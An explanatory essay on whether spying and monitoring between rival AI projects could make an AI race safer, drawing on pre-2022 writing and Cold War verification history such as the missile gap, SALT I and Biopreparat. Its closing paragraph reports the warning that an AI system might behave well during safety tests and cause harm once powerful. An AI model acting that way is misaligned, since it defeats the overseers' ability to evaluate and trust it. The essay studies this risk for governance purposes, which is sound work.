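# Whether spying and monitoring between rival AI projects can steady an AI race: the arguments made before 2022

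## How could spying on a rival make an AI race safer?

An AI race is a contest between states or companies to build powerful artificial intelligence first, in which taking more care means moving more slowly. Each racer has to decide how much time to spend on safety without knowing how far the others have got. Before 2022, a small group of writers asked how racers might learn more about each other. They mostly discussed verification and transparency, which are standard in arms control, and wrote less about espionage (covertly collecting information that its owner wants to keep secret). Their arguments still bear on whether espionage could make a race less dangerous.

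### Two projects that cannot see each other

In an invented example, two projects, North and South, each want to build the first powerful AI system. North needs 18 months to build its system and another six to test it properly. A tested system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an untested one has a 20 per cent chance. North cannot tell how far along South is. South may be level with North and able to finish in 18 months if it skips testing, or it may be a year behind and need 30 months even without testing. The table gives North's chance of finishing first with a system that does not cause a disaster. If both finish in the same month, a coin toss decides who was first.

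| | South is a year behind | South is level and skips its tests | South is level and runs its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| North runs its tests | 98% | 0% | 49% |
| North skips its tests | 80% | 40% | 80% |

A planner at North who assumes the worst case, shown in the middle column, cuts the tests because a 40 per cent chance is better than none. She doesn't have to be sure of the worst case to do this. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that South is level with North and rushing, and otherwise expects South to be a year behind, then testing gives her a 98 − 98*p* per cent chance and skipping the tests gives her 80 − 40*p* per cent. Skipping gives the better chance once *p* passes about 31 per cent. South's planners know just as little about North and make the same kind of guess, so both projects cut their safety work.

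Now suppose North learns that South is a year behind. North can run its tests, finish in month 24 and still be six months ahead. The chance that its system causes a disaster drops from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. South's reaction to the same news is harder to predict. South can no longer win by skipping its tests, so it may relax and run them, or it may look for an even more reckless shortcut.

If South turns out to be level, North's fear was correct, and if it had already cut its tests, it has no reason to restore them. But a North that had put the odds of a level rival at 20 per cent would have been running its tests all along, and the news would make it stop testing. In the model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals who find that they are far apart likewise compete less, and the harm comes when they find that they are close.

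### What the racers are afraid of

A lead is the gap, in time or capability, between the front project and the next. How much a racer fears being behind depends on what a lead is worth. In *AI Governance*, a 2018 research agenda, Allan Dafoe treats large gains from relative advantage as the defining feature of a technology race, and he expects racers to sacrifice safety and transparency to get them. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model built on the same premise, in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first.

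The gains could be very large if there is an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes very fast once AI systems do the work of improving AI. Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a lag of only a few months might then leave a state many technological generations behind. They thought this gap might let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. For comparison, they noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. A lead of several months would be ordinary by that record.

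Shulman and Armstrong had states in mind, and Tomasik (2013) mostly did too. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, he expected governments to take over AI development from firms such as Google and Facebook, or at least to work closely with them. He thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate at all. While states have satellites and intelligence services, companies learn about competitors from former employees, suppliers and published papers. Much of that counts as leakage, which is any unauthorized or unintended flow of information out of a project, whether through spies, staff or accident.

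Spying played a small part in these texts partly because anyone could read most of the AI research that mattered. As late as 2018, Dafoe wrote that basic AI research took place in the open because researchers wanted the recognition that comes with publishing. The literature had also grown out of a debate about regulation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) joined a dispute about treaties by answering the claim that controls on AI would fail as nuclear controls had failed.

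### The security dilemma

North and South are in what political scientists call a security dilemma. One side arms to protect itself, and the other arms in turn because it cannot tell whether the first is preparing to attack. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted the contest. AI fits this pattern well because the same research has enormous civilian value. A computing centre that a state builds for medical research looks, from outside, much like one that it means to use for weapons. Tomasik quotes a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers reports asking cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the United States might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. This reasoning did not depend on evidence that a foreign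 power was close.

Tomasik worried that without good enough verification, a country might find that its rival was arming while it was not. He also thought governments would be less likely to panic if they considered the matter decades in advance, when they could see that there was still time to negotiate without losing much ground. In both cases ignorance makes the dilemma worse, so better information might help.

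### Four ways in which information could help

Monitoring means collecting information about a rival's activity, either covertly or by agreement, so espionage is one form of it. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. Information about a rival could steady a race through reassurance, verification, warning or equalization, and an argument for one of these does not support the others.

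Spying can reassure a project that has overestimated its rival. When North learns that South is a year behind, it restores its tests without asking South for any promise. This may take a spy, because competitors have little reason to trust a project's own account of its progress. A laggard may exaggerate to attract money, and a leader may play down its progress to avoid alarming the others. A spy brings back material that nobody prepared for competitors to see, although a project that suspects a spy can plant false reports. A lead can also make a project more cautious only if the project knows it is ahead. Dafoe's open questions include how confident a leading team can be about its rivals' performance.

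Information about a rival reassures only if the truth is less alarming than what was feared, and it may not be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *AI race*, moving from no information to either private or public information increased the danger. Reassuring news also has to reach the people pressing for speed. Dafoe recalls that American intelligence was well aware of Soviet progress before the satellite Sputnik went up, and that the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade the public that Sputnik was not a significant development. Public alarm still led the United States to reorient its technology policy and create the research agency ARPA within months.

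Verification lets each side check that the other is keeping a pact, and it is most useful where reassurance fails. In the earlier example of a North and a South that are level and know it, each has a 49 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system if both run their tests, and a 40 per cent chance if both skip them. Both would therefore gain from a pact to test. But whichever secretly broke the pact would raise its own chance to 80 per cent, so neither can sign unless it can see whether the other is really running tests. Intelligence services have long done this kind of work. Scalingi, in *Proliferation and Arms Control*, describes monitoring compliance with arms control agreements as a traditional responsibility of intelligence. Jane Vaynman observes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that the agencies and international organizations involved tend to dislike having their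 monitoring called intelligence collection, though practitioners and scholars partly accept the connection.

The pact need not be written. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) points out that states sometimes restrain themselves through tacit agreements. Such an agreement has no inspectors, so unless the parties choose to give each other access, each has to rely on what it can find out for itself. That is probably the best argument for covert monitoring as an aid to verification, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough. According to *The politics of verification*, a chapter on Soviet-American arms control, the "adequacy" of verification and the "trust" between parties are political or subjective ideas, which groups with different interests will interpret in widely different ways. Two ministers could look at the same satellite photograph of South's computing centre and disagree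 about whether South was keeping its word.

Warning means detecting a breakout in time to do something about it. A breakout is a secret or sudden dash to a decisive advantage, in breach of an agreement or of what everyone expected, so warning can help even against a rival that has promised nothing. The time to detect the dash plus the time to respond must be shorter than the dash itself. If South could complete a secret programme in six months, and North needed four months to notice it and three to react, North would be a month too late. Shulman and Armstrong saw a sharp difference from nuclear weapons, because other states can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement after the fact, whereas a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand later sanctions. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign affairs, anyone proposing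 AI verification has to establish, among other things, whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Warning might also deter a breakout, because a project that expects others to notice a dash in its first weeks has less to gain from starting one.

Equalization instead changes the prize. If the winner's methods leak quickly to everyone else, coming second is not so bad, and there is less reason to race. In the example, suppose North values a safe victory by South at some fraction *s* of a victory of its own. When the two are level and South tests, North's prospects are worth 49 + 49*s* if it also tests and 80 if it skips its tests. Testing is the better choice once *s* exceeds about 0.63, so if North expects to share in most of the benefits and trusts South to test, it has no reason to skip. (If it expects South to skip, it still does better by skipping, for any *s* below 1.) Tomasik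 considered the extreme case, in which neither Americans nor Chinese care which government wins, and saw that the race would then be pointless. He hoped to bring this about by weakening nationalism. Leaks would have to do so by spreading the technology, which is much less plausible in an intelligence explosion, since a design that arrives three months late may already be many generations old.

### The case against leakage

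Many who think about AI risk would consider all this perverse. They see a lead as the safest thing in the race, because it is the only source of time for safety work, and leaks reduce it. In the example, North leads by twelve months and needs six of them for testing, which leaves six to spare. Suppose a spy inside North passes the system's design to South and saves South eight months of work. South can now finish in month 22 if it skips its tests, while North, with its tests, cannot finish before month 24. An untested system then wins whether or not North finds out, because North will skip its tests and finish in month 18 if it does, and South will finish first if it doesn't.

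Dafoe thought it arguably preferable for the leaders in an AI race to stop their capabilities from spreading to others, to the extent that a race is likely and that close races carry more catastrophic risk than races with a clear leader. His list of things to check included the claim that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and he cited an economic model of a race that is most intense when the racers are far apart.

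Two things weaken the objection, though they do not remove it. First, a lead lets the leader be careful, but the leader may prefer to use it for something else. Shulman and Armstrong feared an accident that kills everyone, but they also feared that one state might monopolize an intelligence explosion and use it to make its rule permanent. A smaller lead gives the leader less time to prevent accidents, but someone who worries mainly about domination may still welcome it. Second, the remedy for leakage is secrecy, which can get in the way of trust between rival teams, as the *AI race* entry notes.

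### How far a rival has got, and how its system works

Distinguishing between two kinds of information that a spy can obtain removes much of the disagreement. Capability information is knowledge of how far a rival has got, how fast it is moving and whether it is keeping a promise. Examples are a report that South's unreleased model still fails at long programming tasks, and evidence that South has halted a training run it had agreed to halt. Technique information is knowledge of how a rival's system works or is built, which lets the holder copy it. It includes the training code and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the same system.

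Reassurance, verification and warning need only capability information. Equalization needs technique information, and so does the theft in the argument against leakage, where South saved eight months because it received a design. If the spy had reported only that North was a year ahead, South would still have needed 30 months. A person can therefore want rivals to know a great deal about each other's progress and nothing about each other's methods, without contradiction. Capability information carries a different danger, which is that accurate news can make a calm project hurry, as in the level case.

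Outsiders can learn something about a rival's capabilities without access to its system. Dafoe suggested modelling AI progress from inputs such as computing power, talent, data and investment, and an outsider can estimate several of these by counting chips or tracking who hires whom. Such estimates can mislead badly. Dafoe gives the example of a relatively simple change of algorithm that produced massive improvements in a program that played Atari games, which counting chips would not have revealed.

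The two kinds of information can't always be separated. A laggard that learns only that a rival has succeeded at something still learns that the thing is possible and worth paying for. An inspector who checks South's training run for the promised tests may also see how South trains its systems. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that the information that proves compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses. Vaynman describes it as a feature of any agreement with monitoring provisions, and if the exposure is bad enough, the harm to security may well outweigh the benefits of the deal.

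## Did spying steady the nuclear arms race?

Writers on AI races took most of their precedents from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other's nuclear forces for more than two decades before agreeing to limit those forces, and the agreements then protected some of the spying. The United States has declassified many of its intelligence estimates, but historians know much less about what Soviet leaders believed.

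### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik a few weeks later. American agencies had little information about the Soviet program. According to David's (2020) history, based on declassified papers, the United States missed nearly every major Soviet missile advance before it had its own satellites. This account is hard to reconcile with Dafoe's remark that American intelligence was well aware of Soviet progress before Sputnik, though the agencies may have known that a launch was coming without knowing when.

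Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exploited this ignorance. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted the claim as fact. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that the agency released in 2011, describe how the analysts tried to estimate a force they could not see. (Theirs is an insiders' account, and the Air Force comes out of it badly.)

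One method was to count Soviet missile test flights. A panel of outside engineers and officers had expected 20 to 30 between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met again that August, there had been only 15, so it concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The intelligence agencies accepted this in their February 1960 national estimate, but they still had to estimate how many missiles would be ready. They assumed the output of one plant for their low figures and two for their high figures. The Air Force's intelligence chief, who believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, gave even higher figures for the later years.

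The table compares these projections of Soviet ICBM launchers, and two later ones, with the number that American analysts eventually established.

| | Agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Agencies, June 1961 | Agencies, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | no figure | 38 |
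| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies' first projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, so the analysts expected them to deploy it widely. But the missile was huge, needed a lot of support equipment and burned a fuel that could not be kept in its tanks for long. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller model, a decision the analysts could not detect by counting test flights.

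The CIA had been flying the U-2 over the Soviet Union since 1956. The spy plane at first flew too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach, and it took sharp photographs, but by 1960 it had still not covered large parts of the country. That April a working group that had checked about 95 suspected launch sites could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Air Force officers thought the flights were missing the rest. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and he could not explain how so many people would leave no trace.

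A U-2 flight on 1 May 1960 might have settled the argument over the number of Soviet missiles, but a Soviet missile brought the plane down before its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, could photograph the suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The incident caused a diplomatic crisis. A summit in Paris collapsed that month, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped after four years. The American intelligence agencies still could not agree on a number. Their August estimate gave three rival projections for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 missiles, and included 36 footnotes of dissent. Parkinson and Potter remark that the dissents supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

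The agreed number came from Corona, a satellite that photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped its film back to earth in a capsule. The first usable film arrived that same August. The pictures were coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground. The Americans also had a spy, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. In the spring of 1961 he told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. Even so, in June the agencies still could not decide whether they saw few missiles because there were few, or because their coverage was poor and Soviet security was good. Analysts then identified two launch complexes on satellite film from June and July. They could recognize such sites by their close resemblance to the launchers at the test range.

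*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and two of the five complexes they listed as confirmed or possible were in places they had not suspected. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers. Even so, the true number for mid-1963 fell within the range the agencies forecast. A launch complex took around 18 months or more to finish, so much of what would be ready by then was already under construction. The same evidence was less comforting for Western Europe, because it supported an estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets.

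### What the count changed

According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, better counts allowed "policy makers to shift gears", but this shift is hard to see in the number of missiles. John F. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the charge that the United States was falling behind, and in March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. He did not reverse that decision after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet force grew too. In a later estimate, published by the State Department, American agencies put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, more than twice the actual figure for the year before. By 1972 it had passed 1,500, counting launchers under construction.

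Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the United States had more missiles than it needed because in 1961 it could not be sure how many the Soviets would build. With more accurate information, he said, it would have built fewer. This was partly an excuse, since it left out the pressure from Congress and the Air Force, but it also points to a real limit on what the satellites had supplied. By late 1961 McNamara had a fairly good count of Soviet launchers but did not know Soviet plans. The September 1961 estimate said that Moscow could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, and that Soviet leaders had quite possibly not yet decided how many they wanted. If they had not, spying could not have revealed the number.

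The count may still have kept the build-up smaller than it would otherwise have been. The Air Force had wanted far more than the 1,000 Minuteman missiles it eventually got, and a real missile gap would have made its request hard to refuse. This is a plausible guess, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that spying calmed the race.

The American discovery alarmed the Soviet Union. A photograph good enough to count a launcher also shows where it is, and in 1961 the Soviet launchers were few, fixed and unprotected. In September of that year Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States, but Kennedy never ordered it. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Khrushchev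 now knew that his bluff had failed. Many historians count this exposed weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. U-2 photographs of Cuba did give useful warning, and Kennedy had several days to choose a response before he announced that the missiles were there.

### Open Skies

Soviet leaders had been wary of such exposure since at least 1955. At a summit in Geneva that July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The plan became known as Open Skies.

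Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the leaders' discussion of the American plan that evening. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the plan would help neither disarmament nor security, and would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. He thought the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, which the plan left as they were. Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Zhukov, who had led Soviet armies against Germany, that he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

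His advisers developed the argument a week later, at a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, reasoned that no government would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping retaliation, and that mutual inspection could remove that certainty by making surprise impossible. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, thought that states would be less afraid if they knew where their potential enemies' forces were. But Dulles had to rebut Senator William Knowland, who pictured hundreds of Soviet planes arriving on inspection flights and dropping nuclear bombs all at once.

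Khrushchev's objection was self-serving but had substance. Eisenhower also hoped to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet military, according to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival. Both sides would have had the same right to fly, but the closed Soviet Union had much more to reveal than the open United States. Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, read the refusal partly as an understandable effort to hide Soviet weaknesses. The refusal did not hide them for long, because Eisenhower responded by authorizing the U-2 flights. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the start, so Moscow knew it was being watched, but it could do little except protest in private.

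### From tolerated spying to a treaty right

Satellites caused less trouble than planes. At the Paris summit in May 1960, days after his forces had shot down Powers, Khrushchev told the French president that he minded only manned flights over his country. By 1962 both countries had photographic satellites, and neither protested much about the other's. Khrushchev told the American ambassador that summer that he had seen his own side's satellite pictures, which showed airfields and factories but not what the planes were for or what the factories made. Such pictures gave something close to capability information without technique information, and this evidently bothered him less than a spy plane. The spies in the Manhattan Project, by contrast, had taken designs for the bomb itself.

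Soviet tolerance of satellite spying grew unevenly. In September 1963, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations sought a ban on collecting intelligence from satellites. Sislin and Caddell argue that the practice survived because both governments expected to gain more from free access to space than they would lose by it.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote their toleration of each other's monitoring into law in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into limits that each side could check without access to the other's territory. The accords relied on "national technical means of verification",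 a euphemism for a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts. A history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American spy satellites, traces the phrase to the test-ban treaty of 1963, but SIPRI's *Verification* says it was first used in the ABM Treaty. SIPRI appears to be right, since the 1963 treaty has no article on verification.

*1972 SALT I* (1972), the text of the Interim Agreement, sets three rules in Article V that also appear in the ABM Treaty. Each party must use its own national technical means of verification, in keeping with generally recognized principles of international law. Neither may interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", although the concealment rule does not require changes to existing construction practices.

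Before 1972 a government could blind a satellite or put a roof over a missile silo and call it self-defence. The accords signed that year made both acts breaches. If the Soviets built a roof over a silo field, the Americans could object without first proving what was underneath, and they could do so privately in a joint commission that the accords created. The rules did not permit spying in general. They did not protect agents like Penkovsky, and a U-2 flight over Soviet territory would still have violated Soviet airspace.

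These accords are probably the best evidence that spying steadied the nuclear race. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in the intelligence estimates had allowed President Nixon to enter the talks and sign the accords. He was praising his own service, but documents from the negotiations support him. In 1969, when the Nixon administration tried to cancel a new search satellite called HEXAGON, Inlow wrote papers showing that the American proposals all depended on the pictures it would take. *Arms control and satellites* (2022), in The Space Review, says this helped to reverse the cancellation.

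The people who ran the satellites were less confident than the negotiators. NRO officers complained that other agencies were promising too much on their behalf, and tried to tone down optimistic draft studies. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that he could find no reliable way to define a proposed ban on testing MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and release each towards its own target. American spy satellites also released several capsules in space, to return their film to Earth, and an observer could not always distinguish a film capsule from a warhead by weight, drag or any other measurable property. In another document the NRO concluded that, in general, limits on the number of weapons are easier to verify than limits on their quality.

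The negotiators put off the problem of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Both countries then fitted more warheads to the launchers they were allowed to keep, and their stocks of warheads rose steeply during the 1970s. Monitoring had made it possible to limit launchers, because satellites could count them, but the competition continued in warheads and other things that satellites could not count.

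### Inspectors on the ground

Underground nuclear tests had raised a similar difficulty ten years earlier. Seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering three, though they disagreed on other points too. Daley thinks both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, rather than from the science. Inspections would also have created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two governments signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, and both countries continued underground tests for more than 25 years.

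By 1987 Moscow was ready to accept much more monitoring. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, an ICBM which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, and both missiles travelled in canisters. A satellite image might show a canister leaving the factory, but not which missile it held.

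The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk plant for as long as 13 years. The Soviet Union could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The inspectors lived nearby and watched the exits day and night. They could measure vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile and, at Votkinsk, have a handful of canisters opened each year. The Americans there also installed an X-ray machine to see inside the canisters. They had no right to tour the assembly halls. They learned which missiles were leaving the plant but comparatively little about how the Soviets built them.

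Politics explains much of this success. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the treaty, and few of his predecessors would have let American officers live beside a missile factory. The Americans also feared exposure. Their negotiators had called for inspections almost anywhere at short notice. They backed away from the proposal when Moscow began to accept it, because American intelligence officials and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

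### The programme that satellites could not count

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the SALT I accords. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that had no peaceful justification, but they set up no inspectorate. A state that suspected a violation could consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

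The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization for drugs and vaccines, whose institutes worked on weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, tens of thousands of people took part in the wider programme. Satellite pictures would have shown the launch sites of a missile force on that scale, but Biopreparat's buildings looked like pharmaceutical plants and research institutes, and some of them did make medicines.

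In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that the anthrax had come from a weapons laboratory and raised the matter in public the following year, but they could not disprove the Soviet account from outside the country, and some well-qualified American scientists found it believable. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

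Western agencies therefore knew something of the violation, and the American government accused Moscow of it during the 1980s. But the agencies largely missed Biopreparat, and with it the size and ambition of the programme. They learned about it in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the organization was about 15 years old. American and British officials visited four of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced that it worked on weapons, but their hosts denied it. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

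Soviet ignorance may have done as much harm. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were continuing in secret. He said he changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. People who have run illegal programmes have a motive to remember being afraid. But if Alibek's memory is accurate, a mistaken belief like the missile gap lasted two decades because neither Soviet spies nor American openness corrected it.

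### What made missiles countable

Daley describes a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else, so an inspector who sees one has more or less seen the weapon. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of legitimate commercial secrets. An inspector who finds one also has to learn what its owners intend to do with it. The Biological Weapons Convention made this harder by defining a violation partly by purpose.

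Missiles were also easier to monitor than biological weapons because a launch complex took so long to build that a satellite could miss it on several passes and still find it before it was finished. Test missiles flew thousands of kilometres and sent radio signals that American stations could intercept. Biological work went on indoors, and a laboratory could grow a new stock from a small sample within weeks, so even an accurate count of its stocks would soon have been out of date.

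Hidden launchers mattered less as arsenals grew. Once each side had more than 1,000 launchers, 20 hidden ones would have changed the balance by less than 2 per cent. In the middle of 1961, when the Soviet Union had four, 20 hidden ones would have multiplied its force by six. The build-up that spying had failed to prevent therefore made the SALT limits easier to check, which complicates the case for crediting spying with the accords. By contrast, a single undiscovered plant in a secret biological programme might be enough to matter.

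Human sources were valuable in both cases, but the Americans could check Penkovsky's reports against photographs of launch sites. They had no comparable evidence for Pasechnik's account and had to ask to visit the institutes he named. Daley places large clusters of AI chips somewhere between missile silos and fermenters, because they are physical installations that use a great deal of power but have both civilian and military uses.

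## What did Shulman and Armstrong argue about monitoring AI projects?

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong compared AI with nuclear weapons at a time when few governments were thinking about AI treaties. They concluded that states had stronger reasons to control AI than to control the bomb, but would find it harder to check on each other. The argument appears in a 2009 paper, which Shulman wrote alone although some later citations add Armstrong's name, and in *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*, an extended abstract the two wrote in 2011 for a book about the idea of a technological singularity. Shulman worked at the time for the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI.

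Shulman's 2009 paper addressed the worry that progress might become too fast for anyone to oversee once software, whether designed from scratch or copied from a human brain, could do research as well as people can. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down and make time for safety work. Their critics, some of whom cited the nuclear precedent, replied that countries would compete to offer looser rules. Shulman examined how such software differed from nuclear weapons, and the 2011 text takes up the same comparison.

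### From a few months to many generations

Shulman and Armstrong worried mainly about a state that launched an AI version of the Manhattan Project, gained a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, and then used those systems to speed up its research. They were less worried about drones and other automated weapons, because a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter an attacker with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

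A short lead could then matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose human engineers need two years to produce a new generation of military technology. A rival that is six months behind is a quarter of a generation behind. If AI systems make the work 20 times faster, a generation takes about five weeks, and the same six-month lag is five generations. The authors thought a gap of many generations was much more likely to be decisive than a gap of one.

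The gap between the leader and its rivals depends heavily on how much AI speeds up progress. If AI systems only double the pace, a six-month lead is half a generation, and a nuclear-armed rival can probably still defend itself. The gap also depends on how quickly the leader's technology spreads to everyone else, through leaks or agreements. Shulman and Armstrong planned to weigh the leader's internal growth against this spread, using the Industrial Revolution's effect on military power as one historical comparison.

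Shulman and Armstrong thought that if the speed-up were large, the leader could keep its monopoly with much less loss of life and resources than the United States would have suffered to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Governments that feared a rival with such power, or wanted it themselves, would therefore push AI research hard and try to take control of any system that could start an intelligence explosion.

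### One winner, but everyone's accident

Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations made this look extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis confirmed the result in 1946, after the test. Shulman and Armstrong argued that because the risk had looked so small, the episode reveals little about whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon to avoid a large risk of global catastrophe.

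They thought AI might force governments to make that choice. For example, a project could give its systems more computing power so that they ran much faster than human thought or in very large numbers. Research would speed up, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. Systems that made decisions at that pace would also need very general decision methods, which would make their behaviour harder to predict.

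An accident would threaten everyone, while most of the gains would go to the winner. Suppose ten states are equally likely to win a race. Each values its own victory at 100, a rival's safe victory at 60 and a disaster at zero, so with no risk of disaster the race has an expected value of 64 for each state. One state finds a shortcut that adds five percentage points to its chance of winning and one point to the risk of disaster. The better chance of winning raises its expected value by about 2 and the added risk lowers it by about 0.6, so it takes the shortcut. If all ten states do the same, none gains an advantage, the risk of disaster rises by ten points, and the expected value for each falls to 57.6. All ten would do better under a treaty that banned the shortcut, but each would still be tempted to break it.

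The states in this example agree about the size of the risk, but real governments would disagree, and the authors expected the most optimistic or cavalier of them to move ahead. A state that believes its shortcut is safe will not think of itself as reckless, so sharing information about progress would do little to restrain it.

### A treaty worth more and harder to check

Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They observed that deterrence is stable and that nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat. But an AI system capable of starting an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as someone built it, even if its owner never meant to attack anyone.

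Shulman and Armstrong did not expect governments to ban AI research, because each advance brings economic and medical benefits. They doubted that governments would give these up without strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future. They saw more promise in an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety rules and shared the benefits among all the powers. Such an agreement is politically easier than a ban, but monitors must distinguish permitted research from forbidden research, often in the same building.

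Monitors of a nuclear programme can look for rare radioactive materials and large, specialized equipment. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled researchers and computing hardware. They concluded that a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout its members' territory. Monitoring would probably have to cover both, because inspectors who counted only computers could miss a new algorithm that let a small machine do the work of a large one, and inspectors who followed only the researchers could miss a training run.

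They also warned that an AI system might behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it was powerful. They did not apply this warning to verification, but it makes verification even harder, because an inspector could confirm that a rival had run every test it promised without learning whether the system was safe.

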